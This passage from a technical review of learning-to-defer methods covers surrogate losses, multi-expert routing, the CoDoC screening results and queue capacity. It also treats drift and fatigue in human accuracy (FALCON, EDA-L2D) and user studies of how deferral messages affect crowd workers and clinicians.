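For small problems, they wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve exactly. For larger ones, they proposed a new surrogate:

−2 log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥)

When the human is right, this loss depends only on the sum of the two shares, so it does not penalise the classifier for deferring instead of fitting the true label. Mozannar and Sontag's loss still does. The new loss is realizable-consistent, which means that if the chosen type of model contains a perfect pair, minimising the loss finds one. This does not contradict the hardness result, because no one can guarantee that training will reach the minimum.

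In one test on artificial data with 1,000 training cases, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact method reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8%, and the best of the older methods 21.4%. On real datasets, however, the new loss was only about as good as the best older method for each.

### The theory in 2025 and 2026

Mozannar and colleagues left open whether any loss could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that the loss from *Who Should Predict?* has both properties. They also found such losses for more general costs, such as a fee for the human's time. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extended such guarantees to systems with several experts, and *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025)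 extended them to training the rejector after the classifier.

For a single human, theorists have largely settled which training losses are minimized by the optimal rule. Researchers now study how training approaches that minimum, especially with several experts. Adding experts barely changes the optimal rule, which compares the system's top answer with the best expert for the case. But Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that putting all the classes and experts into one softmax causes problems during training.

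Suppose the top answer has a probability of 0.60 and one expert has a 0.75 chance of being right. The answer's ideal share is 0.34, as before. With five identical experts, it drops to 0.60/4.75, or about 0.13, although the four extra experts add nothing useful. Training steps also grow when more experts are right, which can distort the classifier's training. An earlier fix gives credit only to the highest-scoring expert who was right, but this lowers the scores of other experts who were also right, so a specialist who falls slightly behind early in training may never catch up.

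Montreuil and colleagues use a softmax for the classes and give each expert an independent yes-or-no output. Narasimhan and colleagues had already used this split for a single expert. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, their loss outperformed the extended Mozannar–Sontag loss in all 36 matched comparisons. This is good evidence that the fix works on standard test data, but the theory still treats each expert's accuracy as fixed.

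### Adding deferral to a finished model

Many organisations can't retrain the classifier. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, usually gets a locked product. Engineers can still train a separate rejector to decide which cases go to a human. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) restates the optimal rule for a fixed model, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the human's by at least the fee for deferring. The paper's method scores each case once, and an organisation can then change the deferral rate by moving the cut-off, without retraining.

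The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which a team mostly from Google and DeepMind described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how the accuracy of a diagnostic model and of clinicians changes with the model's score. For each past case, it needs only that score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, and it never uses the scan itself. A setting determines how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. CoDoC sends a new case to a clinician if the model's score falls in a range where clinicians did better.

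Positive cases are rare in screening, so many cut-offs can look equally good on the past data. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates. On the larger datasets, smoothing performed almost the same as simply searching for the best cut-offs, but on a small American dataset it performed better.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Normally, two people read each mammogram, and a third sometimes decides the result. This process caught 67.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.1% of the women without cancer. When CoDoC passed uncertain cases to the same process, the figures were 68.3% and 96.9%. The number of women called back fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the number of human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

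Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but their rounded figures imply about 20%. In a summary for DeepMind, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), Dvijotham and Cemgil write that the system achieved this reduction "without missing any true positives". The system still missed nearly a third of cancers, so this can only mean that it caught at least as many as the usual process.

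CoDoC could cut the work further by deferring to one reader instead of the full process. At one setting, this required 0.15 human readings per case, but the system caught 64.4% of the cancers, fewer than the usual process did.

With a different company's model and an American dataset, CoDoC raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut human reading by 53%. The share of cancers caught stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered that share by about three percentage points.

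CoDoC doesn't always help. In tests with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, it improved three but not the two most accurate. To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate score ranges and train on the test data. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC gained almost nothing, so there was no range of scores in which sending those two systems' cases to radiologists would have helped much. A rule that also used the image might still have found some cases worth sending to them, because two X-rays can get the same score for different reasons.

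All of these results come from replaying old decisions. The clinicians had given their opinions in ordinary work, without CoDoC choosing their cases. The calculation assumes that they would be just as accurate if they received only the deferred cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that the research did not take place in real clinics.

### Choosing among several people

A rejector trained on one team's answers may be wrong for the next team. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) therefore proposes a method that needs no retraining when people join or leave. It uses the conformal sets described earlier, which contain the true answer with a chosen probability. If the set has one label, the machine decides. If it has several, the system picks the person who has been best at telling those labels apart. For a picture that could be a cat or a dog, it might choose someone who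 is good with cats and dogs but poor with vehicles over someone with a better overall record.

In one test on the crowdworkers' labels for CIFAR-10, the machine alone was right 92.4% of the time. Asking the most accurate available person about every picture raised accuracy to 98.95%, and Bary and colleagues' new method reached 99.57%. They report up to 11 times less work per expert. Most of that reduction comes from spreading the work among more people. The average number of pictures per person asked fell from 49 to about 4, but the total number people labelled fell only from 9,000 to about 5,600, or 63% of the pictures.

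These figures are for the setting that gave the highest accuracy, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would with a setting chosen in advance. The method also needs a good record of each person's past work. The main test used about 20 answers per class from each worker. With roughly 15 or fewer, the method did worse than always asking the best person, although in practice nobody could tell who that was from so few answers.

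Bary and colleagues also point out that their method estimates how well a person handles each class overall, not how well they handle particular cases within it. It can learn that a moderator is poor at recognising hate speech, but not that the moderator struggles only with posts in a certain dialect. A trained rejector can learn that kind of difference if it appears in the training examples.

### Limited human time

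The optimal rule sends the human every case that the human is more likely than the model to get right, even if that is more than the available staff can handle. The simplest correction is to cap the deferral rate. Mozannar and colleagues do this in their exact method by limiting the share of training cases that the rejector may defer.

When people can read only a limited number of cases, the system should send the ones where a person helps most. Suppose the limit is 500 of the 10,000 cases in the five-band example. Sending people band E prevents 75 errors, because they are wrong on 25% of those cases and the machine is wrong on 40%. A confidence threshold would also choose band E. But if people were wrong on 38% of band E, the threshold would still choose it, even though reading it would prevent only 10 errors and reading 500 cases from band D would prevent 40.

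People may also differ in how many cases they can handle. Bary and colleagues describe DeCCaF, a 2024 method by Alves and colleagues that assigns cases to several experts, taking into account each expert's capacity and how serious false positives are relative to false negatives.

A cap controls the average number of deferrals, but delays also depend on when cases arrive. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 cases an hour and normally receive 90. If 150 cases an hour arrive for three hours, a backlog of 150 builds up. Once arrivals return to normal, the reviewers can clear only 10 extra cases an hour, so they need another 15 hours to catch up, even though the average over the week could still be below 100 an hour.

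*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds this queue to the theory of deferral, which usually assumes that a review has a fixed cost and returns an answer at once. In the paper's model, reviews take longer when the queue is congested. The algorithm also learns from the reviewers' answers, so a long queue delays its training data. Social media platforms commonly use fixed thresholds to choose which posts go to reviewers, but these are hard to justify because a borderline post that is worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth it when it would delay hundreds of others.

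Queues are most dangerous when one event makes many cases uncertain at once. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some late responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that taxis froze and caused traffic jams, and that the company planned to change its software to handle power cuts better.

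Staffing for an ordinary day's deferral rate would not have prevented this, because the requests were not independent. Waiting for a human also caused a problem, because a stopped car blocks the road.

An organisation therefore has to decide in advance what happens to a deferred case if nobody can take it in time. It could let the machine decide, but Mozannar and colleagues warn that a classifier jointly trained to complement a human may have a high error rate on the cases it normally defers. They suggest adding a loss term that trains the classifier on those cases too. This gives up the guarantee of realizable consistency but better prepares the machine for cases a person was supposed to decide.

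## The assumption that human accuracy stays fixed

The optimal rule for learning to defer compares the machine's chance of being right with the human's. Engineers can measure the machine's chance at any time by running the model again. They can't do this with a person, such as a radiologist, so they estimate the human's chance from people's past answers, and the deferral policy relies on that estimate for as long as it is in use.

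### Where the human figure comes from

Mozannar and colleagues state the assumption openly and model the human as "a fixed predictor", a function that returns an answer for each case and never changes. Their seven test datasets are typical of what researchers have to work with. Two use a simulated human, which in one dataset is perfect on some classes of picture and guesses on the rest. Three use answers from people who worked separately from whoever supplied the true labels. In the last two, which contain offensive tweets and chest X-rays, several people labelled each item. Their consensus is treated as the truth, and one labeller picked at random stands in for the human. If that labeller's own vote went into the consensus, he or she will look slightly too accurate.

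The real people in these datasets worked through a mix of easy and hard items that had not been selected for a machine's uncertainty, and they answered without a machine's help. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, a 2021 paper, notes that learning to defer is designed so that neither the human nor the machine sees the other's answer. Old labels therefore fit the theory well, but they fit a fraud team less well because its analysts can see the model's score.

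In an organisation that already runs a deferral system, reviewers work under real conditions but answer only the cases that the machine passes on. Leitão and colleagues point out that analysts who have time to review 5% of purchases can't also supply the answers that training needs for the other 95%. Mozannar and Sontag's helper model, which stands in for missing human answers, works only if the cases with answers resemble those without. In a system that defers its least confident cases, they don't. Leitão and colleagues conclude that an organisation can't use the method to improve an existing deferral system, or retrain it on the data that such a system collects.

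Some answers also never get a mark. If an analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent.

### What the estimate holds constant

A policy based on old labels assumes that people will do equally well on a given case whatever other cases they see that day, and whether it is their tenth or their two-hundredth. It ignores the effect of knowing that the machine's confidence was low, which might make people more careful or less willing to trust an obvious answer. It also assumes that their skill stays the same for years, although a content moderator may have improved since the labelling or fallen behind as slang changed.

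Assuming that human accuracy stays fixed makes it mathematically easier to compare machine decision rules. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2020) treats the machine and the human as two players who each choose from a list of decision rules and look for the pair that works best together. If the human's rule never changes, the ranking of the machine's rules doesn't change either, but if the human is also learning, the best machine rule depends on what the human is doing at the time.

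Bordt and von Luxburg measure regret, the reward that the players lose compared with the best pair of rules, where each case is worth at most 1. With 10,000 yes-or-no cases and 1,000 possible rules for each player, their formula for learning to defer with a fixed human limits expected regret to about 1,290. When both players learn, the limit for their general method is about 23,500, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 10,000. They suspect that the problem really is this hard when a learning human reviews yes-or-no recommendations, but they have not proved it.

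### The five bands with a less accurate human

In the five-band example, people are wrong on 4.45% of all 10,000 cases. A designer who knows only this average will still pick the best policy, because 4.45% is higher than the machine's error rate in bands A and B and lower than its rate in C, D and E. But the designer will forecast 65 machine errors in A and B and about 134 human errors in the other bands, or 199 in total. With people's true error rates in those bands, the total is 400. The forecast is too low even if people behave exactly as before, because the average comes mostly from easy cases that they will no longer see.

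A designer who uses the right rate for each band avoids that mistake but still assumes those rates will stay the same. Suppose the human error rate on deferred cases rises by half after launch.

| Human error in C, D and E | Bands sent to people | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4.45% in each (the designer's forecast) | C, D, E | 199 |
| 6%, 12%, 25% | C, D, E | 400 |
| 9%, 18%, 37.5% | C, D, E | 568 |
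| 9%, 18%, 37.5% | D, E | 553 |
| No human | None | 585 |

Deferral originally prevented 185 of the machine's 585 errors. After the change, the old policy prevents about 17, and the best available policy, which gives band C back to the machine, prevents about 32. Under the old policy, people now have to read about 170 cases to prevent one error, up from 16. If human error rose by slightly more than 55%, the old policy would lead to more errors than using the machine alone.

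A drop in human accuracy would not show up in the machine's own figures. The machine would still make 65 errors on the 7,000 cases it decides, so its selective risk would stay at 0.93%.

A rise of half is an invented figure, but not an extreme one. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The false alarm rate therefore rose from about 17% to 28%, an increase of more than 60%.

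### FALCON: counting the cases a person has read

Two methods from 2026 allow for changes in human accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FALCON, that counts how many cases a person has handled in the current session. The paper mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical.

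FALCON represents the person with a fatigue curve. If ρ is the number of cases deferred so far, the person's accuracy w(ρ) is

w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ/ρ₁)² up to ρ₁ cases, and

w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ₂)]) after that.

The person's accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak after ρ₁ cases as they warm up, and then declines towards w_base. The decline is half complete at ρ₂ cases, and k sets its steepness. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after 10 deferred cases. It then falls to 85% after 75 deferred cases and about 72% after 100.

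The count rises by 1 with each deferral and does not change when the machine decides a case. It never falls during a session, even if the person takes a coffee break. It resets to zero at the start of the next session.

Each deferral can therefore make the person less accurate on later cases. Zhang and colleagues handle this with a constrained Markov decision process, a standard model for choices that affect later choices. At each step, the policy takes in the current case and the count, and picks the machine or the human. A right final answer earns 1. The total number of deferrals must stay between two limits. Setting those limits aside and weighting every case in the session equally, the best policy defers when

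w(ρ) − max P(y | x) ≥ V(ρ) − V(ρ + 1),

where V(ρ) is the expected number of right answers in the rest of the session if the person has already read ρ cases. The left side is the human's advantage on this case, and the right side is the later cost of one more deferral. Suppose the human has a 5-point advantage now, but reading the case would lower their accuracy by 0.2 points on each of 40 later cases. The gain is 0.05 right answers and the cost is 0.08, so the machine should keep the case. During the warm-up the cost can be negative, and it may pay to send people a few cases that the machine would have handled slightly better.

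Zhang and colleagues train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices over many simulated sessions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. One penalty grows while the policy defers too often, and another while it defers too rarely. When the limits on deferral are 55% and 65% of cases, coverage settles at about 40%.

FALCON outscored four earlier methods on four collections of images. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, multiplied by 100, so it is roughly the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, FALCON scored 74.0 and the next best method scored 71.0. On the other three collections, FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

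FALCON's lead depended on how tired the simulated person became. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, every method was trained and tested on the same fatigue curve. FALCON led by 0.8 points when the person's accuracy stayed above 80%, by 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and by 5.0 points when accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. The other methods did not count the person's workload, so these results are good evidence that counting it helps if people tire in this way, but they don't show whether people do.

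The test closest to real human behaviour used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. Zhang and colleagues applied this decline to a simulated person classifying colon tissue. FALCON again did best, but a random number generator still produced the person's answers.

FALCON's policy also depends only on the case and the count, not on whether the person's recent answers were right, so it treats a reader who arrives exhausted the same as one who arrives rested. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a wide range of fatigue curves to help it cope with unfamiliar people, and it did cope with curves of the same general shape.

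A more serious weakness is that every case adds 1 to the count, however hard it is. The simulated errors ignore difficulty too, so at a given count the person is as likely to be right about the clearest picture as about the most confusing one. The designer who forecast 199 errors likewise assumed that people had the same error rate in band A as in band E. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both points and plan to make fatigue depend on the case.

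### EDA-L2D: following the person's recent answers

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick named their method EDA-L2D, for expert-drift-adapted learning to defer. It makes no assumption about the shape of the fatigue curve. The optimal rule is the usual one with a time attached, so the system defers at time t when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x).

The left side is the human's chance of being right at that moment, which the system can estimate from their recent record. The right side has no t because the method assumes the task stays the same.

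Mou and colleagues also find that following these changes helps only if the human's accuracy on some cases crosses the machine's. If the human is better throughout, or worse throughout, the right decision never changes. In the five-band example, a 50% increase in human error makes the human less accurate than the machine only in band C. A system that tracked the change perfectly would therefore avoid only 15 of the 168 extra errors. The other 153 occur because the human is less accurate, and reassigning the bands cannot remove them.

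EDA-L2D makes its estimate with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. At each step the network receives a summary of the current case and a record of whether the person was right on the last deferred case with a known outcome. It produces a "defer" score that is compared with the scores for the possible answers, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method. A simpler version without memory or feedback has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, so it can learn that a person tends to do badly after, say, the thirtieth picture.

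The main test uses CIFAR-10H, a set of labels that 2,571 crowdworkers gave to the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each worker labelled 200 pictures in order. Mou and colleagues found 18 workers whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second. They picked three of these workers and simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell in the same way. The table gives the combined accuracy of the machine and human.

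| Method | Sharp late decline | Temporary lapse | Milder late decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| One "defer" output per position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Both versions clearly beat ordinary learning to defer, but feedback about the person's answers added at most 0.36 percentage points. Almost all of the gain came from learning at which point in the session the simulated person did badly, and that point was the same in training and testing. Feedback helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern, adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy.

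The three workers were also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the crowdworkers declined that much. There would be much less to gain for a typical worker.

Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the three workers' real ones. The recurrent version beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last could be due to chance. This is a better test than the simulation because real people find some pictures harder than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers per worker, so the test can't show whether someone whose accuracy fell after 120 pictures on one day would follow the same pattern on another.

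For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tires and becomes less accurate over each day and over the working week, following a pattern found in trainees' reports. When they scaled the decline to fit the accuracy of real radiologists, it was too small to change the deferral decision at any point in the week. They then exaggerated the decline by multiplying the swings within each day by six, and they describe the result as a stress test. In that test, EDA-L2D raised AUROC, the chance that the system scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, from 0.792 to 0.836. Taken at face value, the unexaggerated decline suggests that a hospital with that model and those radiologists would have gained almost nothing from tracking fatigue.

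A third test, on offensive tweets, used three invented curves, one adapted from FALCON's. The gains were 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

The recurrent network can also do badly when conditions differ from training. In one test, training sessions had 50 pictures and test sessions had 60. For one of the three workers, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than ordinary learning to defer when the worker's accuracy on the extra pictures was 10 points lower than at the end of training. The simpler version reused its last "defer" output and stayed slightly ahead.

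### The limits of feedback

EDA-L2D can measure the person's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the person has been doing badly, it cannot detect a recovery. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional extra case to check for one. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies systems that keep learning during use as experts come and go. In its hardest setting, an expert's accuracy drifts between perfect and random.

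Someone also has to establish the right answer independently. Mou and colleagues tested their method with feedback only every ten steps, and it kept most of its advantage. A colleague might be able to check a content moderator's decision that quickly. In breast screening, a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, long after any fatigue that affected the reader has passed.

If nobody checks the human answers, feedback can't reveal a decline in human accuracy. The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns only from deferred cases, using people's answers as labels to estimate how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence. People's mistakes would therefore look like mistakes by the model.

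Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of people's accuracy to monitor individual workers, and recommend using these records only to decide when to defer to a person. They add that the machine takes over more cases whenever the system rates the person as less reliable. If the machine is wrong, this removes human oversight where it is needed, so they want people to be able to override the machine.

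### A person changed by the queue

Neither method models how a person changes when they receive only hard cases. In FALCON, deferrals change the person, but an easy case has the same effect as a hard one. In EDA-L2D's simulations, the person's accuracy depends on the position in the stream and not on the number of deferrals, so they are equally tired at the fortieth picture whether the system has sent them all of the previous 39 or none.

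EDA-L2D could in principle detect such a change from the person's mistakes, whatever the cause. But it was trained on simulated people whose mistakes were unrelated to the picture, so it could not learn that a run of mistakes may only mean a run of hard cases. With real people, it might interpret mistakes on hard cases as fatigue and stop deferring when the machine is least reliable. This did not do much harm in the replay of real answers, but the workers in that test had labelled easy and hard pictures together, so the replay can't show how they would have done on hard pictures alone.

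Mou and colleagues accept that fatigue may depend on how hard the cases are, and that earlier cases can bias people's judgements. They call for records from real working sessions. FALCON's count could easily give harder cases more weight, but someone would have to find out how much more, and the effect may not be fatigue. A person who sees only doubtful cases might get better at them with practice, or lose the sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

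A model that included such effects would have to let human accuracy depend on the deferral policy. This makes the optimal rule circular, because the best policy depends on human accuracy, which in turn depends on the policy. In the five-band example, giving band C back to the machine saved 15 errors, assuming that people would do just as well on D and E without it. But band C contains the easiest cases in the human's queue. If losing them raised human error on the remaining 1,500 cases by one percentage point, people would make 15 more mistakes, which would cancel the gain. An organisation can't use labels from people who saw every kind of case to predict whether this will happen. It would have to change the queue and then measure how well people do.

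## What the handover tells the human

A deferral system changes the mix of cases a reviewer sees and also gives the reviewer information about each one. The reviewer may know that the system's confidence was low, and may also see its prediction.

A handover suggests that the case is hard, but it doesn't favour either answer. The machine's own label is evidence about the answer, though usually weak evidence. When Bondi and colleagues' system deferred camera-trap pictures, its label was right 57.7% of the time. Suppose a reviewer is 60% sure that a picture is empty and the machine's label is "animal". If the two judgements were independent, the picture would still be slightly more likely to be empty (about 52%), so the reviewer should switch only if they were closer to undecided.

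In practice the judgements overlap, because a distant animal in long grass is hard for both the human and the AI, and this usually makes the AI's guess even less useful. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists ignored this kind of overlap, treating AI predictions as independent of their own information, and also gave the predictions too little weight. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

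### Four messages about deferred pictures

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures that the model had deferred. Of these, 20 came with no message, 20 with a notice that the model had deferred, 20 with only the model's guess, and 20 with both. The researchers varied which pictures came with which message and did not tell participants that the model had deferred all 80.

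With no message, people were right on 58.4% of the pictures. The deferral notice alone raised this to 61.9%. The published averages imply about 59% with the notice and the guess together, and between 56% and 57% with the guess alone.

The guess did harm partly because the team chose the 80 pictures so that the machine was right on exactly half, which made its guesses no better than coin tosses. Participants had reason to expect more, because the machine had been right on nine of their ten practice pictures. Showing the guess alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the guess was wrong, to 41.9%, which is worse than chance. When the deferral notice accompanied a wrong guess, accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the notice seems to have removed most of the harm.

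The loss was bigger than the gain because people and the machine tend to fail on the same pictures. When people saw no message, they agreed with the machine on about 70% of the pictures it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong. So fewer people could gain from seeing a correct guess than could be misled by seeing a wrong one. People also followed the guess more when they were less sure of their own answer.

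Showing the machine's guess would do a little less harm in a real queue, since the machine was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it deferred. If the gains and losses per picture stayed the same, showing the guess would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8, and it would start to help once the machine was right on more than about 63% of deferred pictures.

Bondi and colleagues think the deferral notice helped because people inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people took. Participants who saw the notice on some pictures may also have assumed that the unmarked ones were easy and taken less care over them, in which case part of the 3.5-point difference would be a loss on the unmarked pictures. In a queue that contains only deferred cases, every case would carry the notice, so people couldn't use it to tell which ones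 were hard, and the benefit might be smaller.

All of these figures are far below the 96.1% accuracy of the individual volunteers who had earlier labelled the pictures that the team used to choose the cut-offs. Balancing the 80 pictures explains only about one point of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the difficulty of the deferred pictures, although the volunteers were also different people from the paid participants. If people were right on 96.1% of the 1,297 deferred test pictures, they would remove about 500 of the machine's errors, compared with about 55 at 61.9%.

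### Advice withheld from clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested a deferral message on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Their task was to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia (treated with antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so every case involves three separate decisions.

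The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients and gave each clinician nine of them. The first three came without AI, and for the other six, software scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. Of the clinicians, 125 chosen at random saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them.

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They picked 28 of the 135 scores, and about nine in ten of those 28 were wrong. No real system could choose that well, but this let them study the message separately from the quality of the deferral policy. The clinicians made every decision themselves, so the experiment tests withholding advice rather than a system that decides cases alone.

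The table covers only the decisions to which those 28 scores applied.

| | No AI | Mostly wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnostic false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnostic false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

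Wrong AI scores led clinicians to give unnecessary treatment and to miss patients who needed treatment. Withholding those scores brought unnecessary treatment back to its starting level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for these patients.

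The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. All the clinicians had passed a compulsory check confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but the researchers can't be certain the clinicians fully understood it. The second is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. If the software gives heart failure a score of 85 and defers on pneumonia, the clinician may treat the heart failure and give less thought to the lungs.

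The effect was concentrated among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool at work. Their false negative rate rose by 13 points when the software deferred, compared with 2 points for the 78 who had. Perhaps the experienced clinicians had learned what such a message means. But the researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group was older, more often male and more likely to be physicians. Profession alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since the false negative rate rose about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

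The evidence for undertreatment is weaker than the headline figures suggest. Diagnostic accuracy, which the researchers had named as their main outcome before they collected data, recovered almost completely when the software withheld its scores. Neither the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% nor the difference in treatment accuracy between 62% and 55% was statistically significant.

Another weakness is that every clinician did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have contributed to the later omissions. The comparison between the two randomised groups avoids this problem, and their false negative rates were almost identical, at 41% and 42%. Where the software's scores were correct, clinicians missed slightly fewer conditions in the later cases than in the first three. This is evidence against general tiredness, though the accurate advice could have hidden its effect.

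The cases were also written descriptions in an online survey, and clinicians on a ward may feel more pressure to be accurate. Jabbour and colleagues think more training with the tool might reduce the problem.

### Why the two experiments differ

The deferral notice made crowd workers more accurate but seems to have made clinicians miss more disease. Jabbour and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of decisions per case. Crowd workers had only one question to answer about each camera-trap picture, so when the machine deferred, they saw no other machine answer and had to look for an animal. Clinicians had three questions to answer about each patient with respiratory failure, and when the machine deferred on one, they could still see its clear answers to the others. A clinician who has already found a likely cause may feel that the case is explained.

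The participants also differed. The crowd workers were new to the task and earned a flat £7 for 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning that a picture was hard could easily have made them try harder. Clinicians already know that a patient in respiratory failure is a serious case. Two conservation experts also took the camera-trap test, and the notice improved both their scores. This suggests that expertise alone doesn't cancel the benefit, though two people are too few to be sure.

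Some of the disagreement may come from what the researchers compared. Bondi and colleagues compared marked and unmarked pictures in the same session, after participants had learned about the AI. Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with cases that clinicians judged before they had seen the AI. The camera-trap results also give overall accuracy without separating missed animals from false sightings, so a shift from one to the other could go unnoticed. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time.

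The experiments agree about bad guesses. Showing them lowered accuracy by about 9 points for the crowd workers and 12 for the clinicians.

### Lists of possible answers

When a case is uncertain, the system could show the human several possible answers instead of one guess or none. The conformal sets described earlier do this, and Babbar and colleagues tested them with people on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs.

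In the first experiment, 30 people labelled 18 pictures. Half saw the model's top label, and the other half saw a set of possible labels. Both groups were right 76% of the time, although on a third of the pictures the top label was wrong and the set included the right one. The people who saw sets trusted the model more, rating it 8.0 out of 10 compared with 5.9. A designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore have wrongly concluded that the sets improved people's decisions.

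The second experiment combined sets with deferral. One group of 30 saw a set for each of 15 pictures. A second group saw smaller sets for 12 of the pictures and no suggestion for the other three, which the system deferred. The group with deferral was right 76% of the time, and the group without it 67%. On the 12 pictures where both groups saw sets, the figures were 88% and 81%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

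Babbar and colleagues chose the three deferred pictures because their sets did not contain the right answer. People who saw those sets picked one of the wrong labels 93% of the time. The published averages imply that people who saw no set were right a little over a quarter of the time, which is still poor but much better. This shows that a misleading set can make people much less accurate, but not how often that would happen. Three pictures chosen for their misleading sets can't represent a normal queue, and this method's sets should omit the right answer only about one time in ten.

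### When the guess helps

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where showing people the model's guesses did help. The study used the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 language model, was least confident, on topics including graduate-level science and the detection of deception. People got 28.4% right on their own and 38.3% when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. The model alone did about as well (37.7%).

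The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. So the suggestions mostly passed on the model's correct answers and did little to help people catch its mistakes.

The difference from the camera-trap result makes sense, because the model was more accurate than people on these questions but less accurate than people on the 80 pictures. But a well-designed deferral policy sends people the cases where they are more likely than the model to be right, so the model's guess on those cases is usually weaker than the reviewer's own answer.

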